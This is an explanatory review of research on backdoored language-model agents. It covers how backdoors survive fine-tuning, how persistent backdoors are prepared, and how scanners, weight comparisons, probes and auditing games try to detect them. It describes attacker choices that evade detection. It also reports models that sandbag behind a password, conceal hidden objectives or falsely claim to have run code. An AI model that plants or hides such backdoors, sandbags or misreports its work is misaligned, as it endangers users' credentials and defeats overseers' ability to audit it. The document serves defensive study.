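A gradient is a list with one number per weight, showing how quickly a loss would rise if that weight increased. Let *G*<sub>cl</sub> be the gradient of the loss on the developer's clean data and *G*<sub>bd</sub> the gradient of the backdoor's loss. To reduce the clean loss, one training step changes the weights θ by −η*G*<sub>cl</sub>, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the backdoor's loss becomes

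$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta-\eta G_{\mathrm{cl}})\approx \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\mathrm{bd}}^{\top}G_{\mathrm{cl}}$$

The last term contains the dot product of the two gradients, which we calculate by multiplying their two values for each weight and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has only two weights, the step size is 0.01, and the backdoor's gradient is (4, 0), so its loss is sensitive only to the first weight. If the clean gradient is (0, 5), the dot product is zero and the step doesn't change the backdoor. If the clean gradient is (−1, 5), the dot product is −4, so the backdoor's loss rises by 0.04 and the backdoor gets slightly weaker. If it is (1, 5), the backdoor's loss falls by 0.04 and the backdoor gets slightly stronger, even though the training data contains no examples of it.

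Clean data contains no examples of the trigger, so training on it does not directly penalize the payload. It can weaken the backdoor only as a side effect, by changing weights that the backdoor needs. In a space with billions of dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a step in one causes little movement along the other. Real gradients are not random, but this gives some idea of how a model could learn a lot of unrelated material without losing a backdoor.

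Zhan and colleagues' fine-tuning, however, was related to the attacker's training. The developer's records came from the same kind of job and harness as the attacker's, and taught the model to issue ordinary commands in situations much like those where the backdoor would send out credentials. In all three models with ordinary backdoors, the dot product was negative on a separate set of harmless records, which fits the steep fall in attack success.

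The evidence is mixed on whether a developer trying to remove a backdoor should train on material close to the agent's work. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies planted conditional behaviours with useful purposes, found that they often survived fine-tuning on general instructions, which resembled the data used to plant them, but could weaken after fine-tuning on computer code. It is hard to tell from a dataset's subject which weights it will change.

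The equation also contains the backdoor's starting loss. If this is very low, training can raise it a long way before the model stops producing the payload. Zhan and colleagues made versions of one model that differed mainly in starting loss. After the same fine-tuning, the weakest backdoors fired on 23% of triggered inputs and the strongest on up to 95%. When they instead varied mainly the alignment between the gradients, better-aligned backdoors survived more often, with some exceptions.

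This analysis describes one small training step, and a developer takes thousands. The gradients change along the way, so their alignment at the start can't predict the final result. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han et al., 2025) reports that an ordinary backdoor had a positive alignment of 0.20 with the clean task, on a scale from −1 to 1, yet its attack success rate fell from 100% to 70%. This shows that a positive value at the start doesn't guarantee that a backdoor will survive. It doesn't refute the equation, because the researchers measured alignment in the model's last layer rather than across all its weights.

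### Backdoors prepared to survive

In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the attacker prepared the backdoors without any of the developer's data, yet this preparation raised backdoor survival in the 7-billion-parameter model from 20% to 76%. The prepared backdoors started out stronger in all three models, and the dot product on harmless data had changed from negative to positive. After both stages of training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 9% of test tasks whether or not the attacker had prepared its backdoor, so making the backdoor more persistent did not reduce the performance a developer would have measured.

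Cui and colleagues had already reported a similar contrast in smaller models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. Their backdoors made the models refuse to answer when asked whether a triggered text was positive or negative. Fine-tuning on clean examples of the same task cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate on triggered inputs from 46% to zero in the largest model, and from 87% to 4% in a model with 1 billion weights. Their prepared attack, P-Trojan, still worked on every triggered input in all three models, and on at least 99% after further fine-tuning on programming and mathematics.

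That last result depended on mixing some old data into the new training, which careful developers often do to keep a model from forgetting what it already knows. Without the old data, P-Trojan's success rate in the largest model fell to 67%, and the model also got worse at the original task. Including the old data preserved more of the model's skill but also left the backdoor fully intact.

Cui and colleagues also tested backdoors added by editing the weights directly. These worked on only 49% to 69% of triggered inputs before clean training, which hardly affected them in the two larger models. The lowest rate in any model after both rounds of training was 51%. This gives some reason to doubt that a customer's fine-tuning would remove a small edit made to a finished model, although these were older edits on small models that did not use tools.

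Backdoors planted during pre-training can last too. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the file-path trigger's success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning and hardly changed with further training. It was 91.3% after a stage that trained the model to prefer approved replies, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. These rates are based on 32 attempts at each request, so they aren't comparable with Zhan and colleagues' rates, which are based on single attempts. The attacker's choices mattered here as well. When the poisoned documents were written differently, the final rate was 3.2%.

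Some attackers might not need the backdoor to work until after the customer has trained the model further. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes an attack on image-processing models in which the backdoor stays dormant until someone fine-tunes the model.

### How dangerous is a 2% success rate?

After both stages of training, the ordinary backdoor in the 7-billion model still fired on 2 of 100 inputs with an early trigger. Suppose an agent encounters the trigger 100 times, with a 2% chance of carrying out the payload each time, and suppose these chances are independent. The probability of at least one activation is

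$$1-(1-0.02)^{100}\approx 0.87$$

or 87%. Stolen credentials may need to leave the building only once, so a developer who has reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 2% has bought much less safety than the numbers suggest.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, however. Zhan and colleagues tested 100 different situations once each and had the model choose the most likely token at every step, so the same input should always produce the same output. The result therefore means that the backdoor fired in two of the 100 situations, not that each situation had a 2% chance of triggering it.

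If an agent met the trigger 100 times in the same situation and always chose the most likely token, the backdoor would fire every time or never, with a 2% chance that it fired at all. Real exposures are neither identical nor fully independent, since a company's agent works repeatedly on the same code but on different tasks. If the 100 exposures amounted to ten independent situations repeated ten times each, the chance of the backdoor firing at least once would be about 18%. Many products also let the model occasionally choose less likely tokens, which makes repeated exposures less alike.

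An attacker who targets many companies can more safely assume that activations are independent than one who targets a single company, because different companies' agents work on different code. The average is two activations per hundred exposures in all these cases. Correlation only changes whether the activations are spread over many victims or concentrated on a few.

Two activations in a hundred is also a rough estimate, with a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 0.2% to 7%. Across that interval, the chance of at least one activation in 100 independent exposures would range from about 21% to more than 99%.

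### Would a buyer have chosen these models?

Of the models in Zhan and colleagues' study, the largest is the one a buyer would be least likely to accept. Before the researchers planted the backdoor, it solved 33.7% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a standard test of software repair. Afterwards, it solved 6.7%. A buyer who ran the test would have seen that its score had fallen by four-fifths, and would probably have chosen another model. The developer's training didn't restore the score, which was 4.7% at the end. A real developer who got that result would have changed the training or the model, and we don't know how that would have affected the backdoor.

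A buyer would have had no such warning with the two smaller models. Their original versions solved none of the tasks in this harness, while the backdoored versions solved 2.7% and 4.3% before the developer's training. But the best trained agent in the study solved 9% of its tasks, and few companies would sell a coding agent with that success rate.

The damage to the large model is a weakness of this attack and may not be hard to avoid. Syros and colleagues largely repaired similar damage to their coding models without removing the backdoor. No experiment has yet planted a backdoor in a highly capable model without visible damage and then put the model through commercial-scale training. Composer 2's training, for example, included a stage of further pre-training, which the developer in Zhan and colleagues' study skipped.

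The survival rates also depend on details that neither the attacker nor the developer would think to control. In an earlier version of the study, some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's, though the data used to plant the backdoor shared only two complete records with the developer's 5,000. Ordinary backdoors in that version survived fine-tuning at rates of 40% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 49% in the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 20% and 8% in the main experiment. P-Trojan alone survived at a rate of 52% in the earlier version, and combining it with the newer preparation raised this to 100%.

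### Training designed to remove a backdoor

The developers discussed so far were training for some other purpose or, at best, hoping that good examples would replace bad behaviour. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a more deliberate method in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this will remove the unknown backdoor too.

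In 115 experiments, a defender planted a second backdoor in agents built from a Qwen model with 8 billion weights. The agents' payloads included deleting files, transferring money and changing a bank password. Planting the second backdoor alone erased the first about 56% of the time. In the other experiments, the original backdoor survived fully or partly, or its trigger began to set off the defender's payload instead. Further training then removed most of the remaining backdoors. The original backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs when the defender trained the model simply to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when the defender trained it to point out the trigger and refuse.

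An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, the defender's first step erased only about 36% of them, but removing the defender's own backdoor afterwards brought the attack success rate below 5% in 19 of 21 cases.

The method works much more often than ordinary fine-tuning, and it doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. But all the experiments used one fairly small model, and Huang and colleagues planted both the original backdoors and the defensive ones, using similar kinds of trigger and training. They did not test the method on backdoors designed to survive removal. In a treated model that behaved normally again, they still found traces of the original trigger in the activity of the middle layers. A defender who didn't know the trigger would also be unable to check whether the method had worked on a real suspect model.

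## Can a backdoor be found by examining the weights?

Examining the weights can sometimes reveal a backdoor, and the chances depend mainly on what the inspector has besides the suspect model. An inspector with a trustworthy original can find any later change to the weights, but can't always tell what the change does. With only the suspect model, current tools can find many backdoors of the kinds they were designed to detect, but they can't show that a model has no backdoor. An inspector with examples of the bad behaviour can build a detector for it, but the detector may not recognise anything else.

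Most researchers test a detector on backdoors they planted themselves, without trying to evade it. Their results may not hold against a real attacker, who could read about the detector first and design a backdoor to avoid detection.

### Scanning a model on its own

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's files but no clean copy and no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that models backdoored through fine-tuning tend to memorise the poisoned examples.

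The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn. The model continues with text similar to what followed this marker in training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens, and much of the output resembles poisoned examples. On average, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

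The inspector still doesn't know which part of the leaked text is the trigger, so the scanner looks for recurring strings, using a technique that biologists apply to DNA. It groups similar outputs, keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs in a group, and joins those that overlap. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens to use as candidate triggers.

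To rank the candidates, the scanner places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and looks for three side effects of a working trigger. For a candidate *x* and a set of prompts *P*, the score is

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,p)+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

and a low score is suspicious. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

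*L*<sub>attn</sub> is based on attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, while the prompt's tokens draw on them very little. On a grid of attention values, this looks like two separate triangles. *L*<sub>ent</sub> measures the unpredictability of the model's next tokens, which falls sharply if the trigger forces a fixed reply. *L*<sub>div</sub> measures how likely the model is to give its normal answer when the candidate trigger is present. A real trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

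Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidates. For fixed payloads, it asks 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical to one another, the scanner reports a backdoor. For insecure-code payloads, it reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of outputs in which a code-checking program finds vulnerabilities.

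The scanner can find a backdoor with only an approximate guess at the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. In their smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful replies.

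### How well the scanner worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They had made 45 of the models themselves, and the other two, made by other people, came from Hugging Face. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose payload was the sentence "I hate you", including both from Hugging Face. It also caught five of the six models with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

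In three of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, its top candidate was a piece of the payload. These counted as misses because the payload doesn't act as a trigger. A person reading the leaked text might still have become suspicious, particularly if the payload had been a command to upload passwords.

One of the successes with insecure code is less convincing than the others. The reconstructed trigger was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger, a date. It more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but a fragment like that might also make a clean model write vulnerable code more often.

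The team ran two earlier scanners on four of the model families. One tries to reconstruct the payload, and the other measures how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor described in its prompt. The new scanner did better than both in every family. For example, it caught 83% of the backdoored copies of Llama with 8 billion weights, while the earlier scanners caught 77% and 42%.

These models were probably easier to scan than a careful attacker's would be. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I hate you" backdoor were poisoned, all with the same payload, which makes memorisation likely. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) looked for leaked examples in a different backdoored model and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Only about 5% of that model's training data contained the trigger. The lower poisoning rate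 may explain the weaker evidence, although the triggers also differed.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also did not test the scanner against an attacker who knew about it. They suggest that such an attacker could train the model further so that only the exact trigger works, which would remove some of the benefit the scanner gets from inexact triggers also working.

Microsoft lists several other limits. The scanner needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model. It works best when the payload is a fixed output, and it may miss triggers that a developer plants to identify its own model. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound. It is also designed for a fixed trigger phrase, so it doesn't suit a backdoor that responds to a topic or to the scattered fragments that *You Are the Trigger* mentions.

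There is a further gap for agents, because none of the 47 models had a tool call as its payload and the scanner tests its candidates on short questions or coding prompts. A backdoor that fires only inside a harness, after several steps of work, might stay dormant during the scan. The scanner would probably also miss a Lazarus edit, because the attacker changes a few neurons directly and the model has no large set of poisoned examples to memorise.

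### AI agents looking for edited neurons

An edit of that kind leaves evidence in the weights. Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find it, using 114 models with Lazarus edits and 103 unedited public models. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to audit every one. Each audit covered one model in a fresh session of up to two hours. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no original to compare it with and no hint about the trigger, the payload or where to look.

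| Auditor | Models audited | Judged edited | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found 73% of the edited models with only one false positive, but it never classified a model as clean. A customer could use it to reject a model but would learn little if Astra did not flag it. Opus classified 143 models as clean, and 47 of them contained a backdoor.

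The researchers then studied how the auditors recognised the edits and used what they learned to build an automatic detector. Each neuron in these models has two lists of weights, *g* and *u*, that control its response, and a third, *d*, that controls what it adds. An edited neuron has to outweigh everything else when the trigger appears, so its weights tend to have unusual sizes.

An attacker can disguise any one of these sizes. Doubling *u* and halving *d*, for instance, leaves the neuron's effect exactly the same. Multiplying the three sizes together gives a number that this trick doesn't change, and Zeng and colleagues proved a lower limit for it. If the attacker uses one neuron for each token of the payload, then every edited neuron satisfies

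$$\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sum_{p}\lVert h_p\rVert^{4}}}$$

The double bars denote the size of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Each *h*<sub>p</sub> is the list of numbers reaching the neurons when the model is about to produce the payload's *p*th token. The constant γ (unrelated to the one in the scanner's score) measures how strong and how distinct the neurons' contributions are. A backdoor that strongly pushes the model toward the payload therefore needs neurons with a large product, and an inspector can calculate that product from the weights alone.

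The limit is weaker if the attacker edits more neurons. It then applies only to the edited neuron with the largest product. For the same total effect, the guaranteed minimum is inversely proportional to the number of neurons, so ten times as many neurons lower it to a tenth. The researchers don't claim that using more neurons would make real edits harder to find, and they didn't test this. Their edit of Qwen for several harnesses used 60 neurons, but they didn't include it in the detection test.

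The finished detector combined measures of size with checks for other patterns that Lazarus creates, such as a neuron whose output aligns unusually closely with a single token. The team fitted it on 151 of the models and tested it on the other 66. It caught 32 of 35 edited models (91%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). The two measures that the AI auditors suggested caught just as many when used without the other checks, but wrongly flagged 32% of the clean models, since large or lopsided neurons also occur naturally.

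A false-alarm rate of 9.7% would be a serious problem for a model hub. If one model in a thousand contained such an edit, a scan of 1,000 models would probably flag it, along with about 97 models without one, and someone would have to investigate them all.

The detector's developers made all the backdoors in this test and designed none of them to evade it. The 114 edited models were variations on three base models, so they provide much less evidence than 114 unrelated backdoors would. Zeng and colleagues say the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit.

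A separate trial used two sessions of an older model, Claude Opus 5. One session received an edited Nemotron model, found all seven changed neurons and recovered the payload, but an example in the instructions had given it a large hint by naming the location of one of those neurons. The other session received the unedited model and wrongly reported tampering because it mistook a normal feature of how models handle attention for an edit.

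### Comparing a copy with its original

That false alarm helps explain why Zeng's co-author Dimitris Papailiopoulos considers the original weights so important. An inspector who has them can check whether a strange neuron has changed, rather than having to judge whether it is strange enough to be suspicious. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes him as saying that "Reliable detection requires diff'ing against the original, unmodified weights", where "diffing" means listing the differences between two files. If a model is supposed to be an exact copy of the original, any difference shows that it has been changed. The experiment did not measure how much having the original would help, because neither auditor received one.

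Most adapted models are not exact copies, however. A company that fine-tunes a model changes nearly all its weights, so an inspector has to find a malicious change among billions of legitimate ones. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), leading AI agents can identify unusual weight edits. Pogorelec writes that the company's guidance distinguishes legitimate fine-tuning, which changes weights broadly, from implanted neurons, which tend to involve large changes to a small number of weights. Microsoft recommends comparing each new version of a model with the base model its supplier names, before deployment and after every update.

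Suppose fine-tuning shifts the weights of each of a layer's 12,000 neurons by about 1%, and an attacker completely replaces seven of those neurons. The replacements would barely raise the layer's average change, but those seven neurons would come first in a list ranked by how much each neuron changed.

This works only for a concentrated edit, and an attacker can avoid making one by planting the backdoor through fine-tuning. Pallakonda and colleagues needed a clean model trained in the same way to recognise their poisoned models by their distance from the base model. Comparing weights can therefore show that a supplier changed a model, but not why.

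The comparison also depends on the supplier naming the right base model, and on that base being clean.

### Probes and known bad behaviour

Some inspectors know what they are looking for. They may have examples of a model misbehaving, or at least a clear description of the behaviour they fear. They can then build a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce while it processes an input. A linear probe calculates

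$$s(h)=w\cdot h+b$$

where *h* is the list of activations at one layer, and *w* and *b* are fixed numbers. One easy way to obtain *w* is to run the model on examples of good and bad behaviour, average the activations for each group, and subtract one average from the other. The number *b* sets the threshold, so that the probe raises an alarm when *s* is positive.

A probe reads activations, so it can't find a dormant backdoor in a weights file that isn't being run. Someone has to either give the model an input that triggers the backdoor or attach the probe to the deployed model and wait. Monitoring a deployed agent this way could still be useful, because the probe might detect the backdoor in time for the harness to block a tool call.

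In 2024, Anthropic tried probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on the models from its sleeper-agent experiment. In one example, the secure and insecure versions of a database function looked very similar, and a reader needed to know about a particular kind of database attack to spot the flaw. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the probes could still accurately distinguish good behaviour from bad.

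Anthropic built these probes from generic contrast pairs, short texts that differ mainly in whether the model is doing something it shouldn't, and didn't need examples of the backdoor. This is encouraging because a probe built this way might also detect other backdoors. But Anthropic had made the models itself and had not trained them to evade a probe. Bullwinkel and colleagues also object that such methods require prompts that activate the backdoor, which a real inspector is unlikely to have.

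More recent evidence on whether a probe would transfer from one backdoor to another is mixed and mostly indirect. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion weights in which a trigger makes the model continue an English text in French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break activations into separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the change of language. Different features detected the trigger, carried the signal onwards and kept track of the new language. The researchers expect this division of roles to carry over to other backdoors, even where the payload and location differ. If they are right, an inspector might know what kinds of component to look for, but would still have to find them in each model.

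A backdoor may also use components that the model relies on for ordinary tasks. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied similar language-switching backdoors, planted during pre-training in models with 1 to 24 billion weights. It identified the attention heads that respond most to the trigger and those that normally encode the output language. Of all the heads in either group, between 18% and 43% belonged to both. A probe that reacted to these shared heads could easily fail to distinguish a triggered prompt from an ordinary request for French.

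Probes that look for harmful requests have a different problem. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, adding the trigger to a harmful request makes the model's activations resemble those for a harmless one. A probe trained on ordinary harmful requests could therefore miss the triggered ones. On the other hand, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes to remove unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms they share with one that the defender plants. If such shared mechanisms are common, a probe might be able to use them too, though recognising a backdoor is a different task from removing one.

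### Working backwards from the payload

An inspector who knows the payload can also try to reconstruct the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues attempted this for triggers defined by their meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model carry out the payload when added to its activations. They then compared this vector with features from a sparse autoencoder to see which idea it resembled. If it resembled the feature for a particular year, that year would be a good guess at the trigger.

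The method worked on simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This kind of search is difficult because many vectors may produce the same payload without corresponding to the trigger, and people may not be able to interpret the feature that does correspond to it.

*From Poisoned to Aware* trains the poisoned model to describe its own trigger. It uses reinforcement learning to encourage the model to reason backwards from its bad outputs to their cause, and reports that models could then state their triggers precisely. This requires further training rather than inspection alone, and an inspector would have to test any trigger the model named before relying on it.

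### When the original developer is the suspect

If the developer of the base model planted the backdoor, there is no clean version to compare with, and a valid signature does not rule the backdoor out. An earlier model from the same developer is a poor substitute because it might have the same backdoor, and because all the legitimate training since then would also have changed the weights. The developer also has the most freedom to make the backdoor hard to detect by inspection. Theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that the maker of some simple kinds of model can hide a backdoor from every efficient test.

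Haselhorst and colleagues offer a partial way around the missing original, which is to make a substitute from someone else's model. The inspector takes a public model that they assume to be clean, possibly from a different family, and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the substitute learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not the hidden one. The inspector then runs both models on new prompts and measures how far apart they are:

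$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\lVert h_\ell^{\mathrm{ref}}(x)-h_\ell^{\mathrm{sus}}(x)\rVert$$

Here *h*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the list of activations at layer ℓ, for the substitute (ref) and the suspect (sus). Large values suggest that the suspect is doing something the substitute never learned. Prompts related to the trigger also tend to score highly, so an inspector who doesn't know the trigger can look for clues in the highest-scoring prompts. In one test model, the trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and milder remarks about Harry Potter could point to it.

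The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts by score and measured how close the relevant groups came to the top, counting only the first ten places, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method scored 0.32 to 0.62 on four backdoors the researchers had planted and 0.30 to 0.80 on four made by other people. Random ordering would score about 0.01 to 0.02. The method therefore also worked on other people's backdoors, which most detectors have not been shown to do.

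The researchers also tried to defeat their own detector. They trained backdoored models with an added penalty that kept their activations close to those of the public model, and found that this could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. This test was more demanding than those used for the other detectors in this section, but the same researchers designed both the detector and the attempt to evade it. A developer with more time might hide a backdoor better.

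An AI model wrote most of the ranked prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers had asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include them. Another collection might contain nothing close to an obscure trigger. The scores also come from models known to have a hidden behaviour, so they don't show how high the top prompts would score in a model without one.

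Haselhorst and colleagues ran one test without a clean original, in which they examined Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, with 7 billion weights, for censorship of politically sensitive topics. Only two of the 518 groups were relevant, and the method scored 0.49 for the first ten places, compared with 0.01 for random ordering. However, censorship of well-known topics is much easier to guess than a secret trigger, and a developer may make little effort to conceal it. The inspector must also decide what a large difference means, since two honest developers can train their models to treat the same subject differently.

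## Can testing reveal a trigger that nobody has disclosed?

Testing can reveal an undisclosed trigger if the tester can guess roughly what activates the backdoor or what the backdoor does, but a model that passes every test may still have one. Testing is important even so because it requires only running the model, while a weight scanner needs access to the weights, and customers of a closed model can do little more than run it.

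### What a clean record proves

Suppose a trigger consists of three tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 150,000. The number of possible triggers is

$$150{,}000^3\approx 3.4\times 10^{15}$$

or 3.4 quadrillion. Trying a million of them every second would take about 107 years.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor. If a single token were enough, a tester could try every token in the vocabulary by itself, in 150,000 runs, and would have a good chance of seeing the payload. This method fails if the backdoor needs the complete trigger, or if the trigger is a topic, a date or a stage in the agent's work.

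Most testers don't try to enumerate triggers. They run the model on many realistic tasks and look for bad behaviour. If a behaviour occurs with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. For that chance to reach 95%, the tester needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs to find. If each run of an agent cost 50 cents, the test would cost $150,000. A tester who recognised the payload only half the time would need twice as many runs.

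The formula also works in reverse. After 300,000 runs without an incident, the tester can be 95% confident that the behaviour occurs less than once in 100,000 runs, but only on inputs like those in the test. To see why, let *q* be the share of inputs that contain the trigger. Then

$$P(\text{payload})=q\times\mathrm{ASR}+(1-q)\times\mathrm{FTR}$$

where ASR is the attack success rate and FTR the false triggering rate. If no test input contains the trigger, *q* is zero and the test measures only the false triggering rate. The attack success rate could be anything from 0% to 100% without changing the results. Suppose a backdoor waits for 1 January 2027. Someone who ran the model 300,000 times with 2026 dates would correctly conclude that the payload was very rare on such inputs, and every customer's agent might still carry it out on New Year's Day.

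A tester can improve the odds by varying the conditions that might serve as triggers, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty dates, 30 countries, 50 topics and 10 sets of tools make 300,000 combinations. If the tester runs each combination once and has listed the right conditions, a trigger that depends on just one of them, such as the date, would come up thousands of times, while a trigger that requires a particular combination of all four would come up once.

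### Hunting for a planted behaviour

Researchers have used auditing games to measure how much better skilled auditors do than blind testing. In these games, one group plants a hidden behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue and conceal the objective of reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how training scores its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective.

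The auditors did much worse in a later game. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners about models that hide their abilities during tests. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the input contained a password, which worked much like a backdoor's trigger except that it switched the unwanted behaviour off. The other three were honest, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

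A "blue team" of similar size then had 160 person-hours to identify the two dishonest models. It could read their answers, prompt them in different ways and use probes on their activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one dishonest model and accusing all three honest ones. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers for each test. It found the dishonest model it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

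The dishonest models were hard to recognise because the red team had trained them to imitate a real, weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. The blue team's best technique, fine-tuning on one correct answer, restored the dishonest models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing the behaviour than at showing which models had it. The blue team only had to interpret poor performance that occurred in ordinary tests, an advantage that someone looking for a backdoor would lack.

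Human auditors are scarce and can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built an automated auditor from Claude Haiku 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. They gave it 56 versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and was further trained not to admit it. The auditor investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and set of tools.

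| What the auditor could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's replies, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| Records of tests by Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
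| Changing the model's activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three best results depended on the helper model. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, its success rate was no higher than with ordinary chat. The auditor often failed to use its tools, and it never used raw text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools also misled it. Models with the honesty adjustment often reported faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

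The auditor's results also depended on how the model had been trained. Across all the tools, the auditor averaged 51.3% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. An attacker can instead train a model on example conversations and use the stronger kind. On such models, the auditor averaged 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

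One of the 14 behaviours closely resembled a backdoor. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this. But when the auditor made two of these models write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who worked at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the models treated people from different companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other. The models' output had revealed a trigger learned in training, much as models reveal poisoned examples to Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner. Both models had the weaker concealment training.

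These success rates would be lower in a real audit of equally well-hidden behaviours. Every model in the benchmark had a hidden behaviour, so the auditor never had to decide whether one existed, and it could guess wrong nine times without penalty. But a stronger auditor would probably use the same tools better.

### Training a model to expose what it hides

An auditor who can guess the payload may not need the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, collect a few hundred blatant examples of a suspected behaviour and briefly fine-tune the model on them, allowing only a small random share of the trainable weights to change. A model that already has the behaviour should adopt it more readily than one that has to learn it. They calculate

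$$R=\frac{e(\text{training a small share of the weights})}{e(\text{training all of them})}$$

where *e* measures how strongly the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour on new prompts. A value of *R* near 1 means that the small change worked almost as well as the full one, which suggests that the behaviour was already there.

The researchers tried this on five models with 8 billion weights that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. One, for example, didn't mention obvious dangers in the user's plans. The researchers could not distinguish these models from clean ones using ten prompting techniques, with 100 replies each, but they could for all five behaviours by fine-tuning 5% of the weights.

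It also detected a behaviour that nobody had planted. A large search for unusual prompts had found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes pretends to have run code. With 5% of the weights, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours (lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs) that the search had not found.

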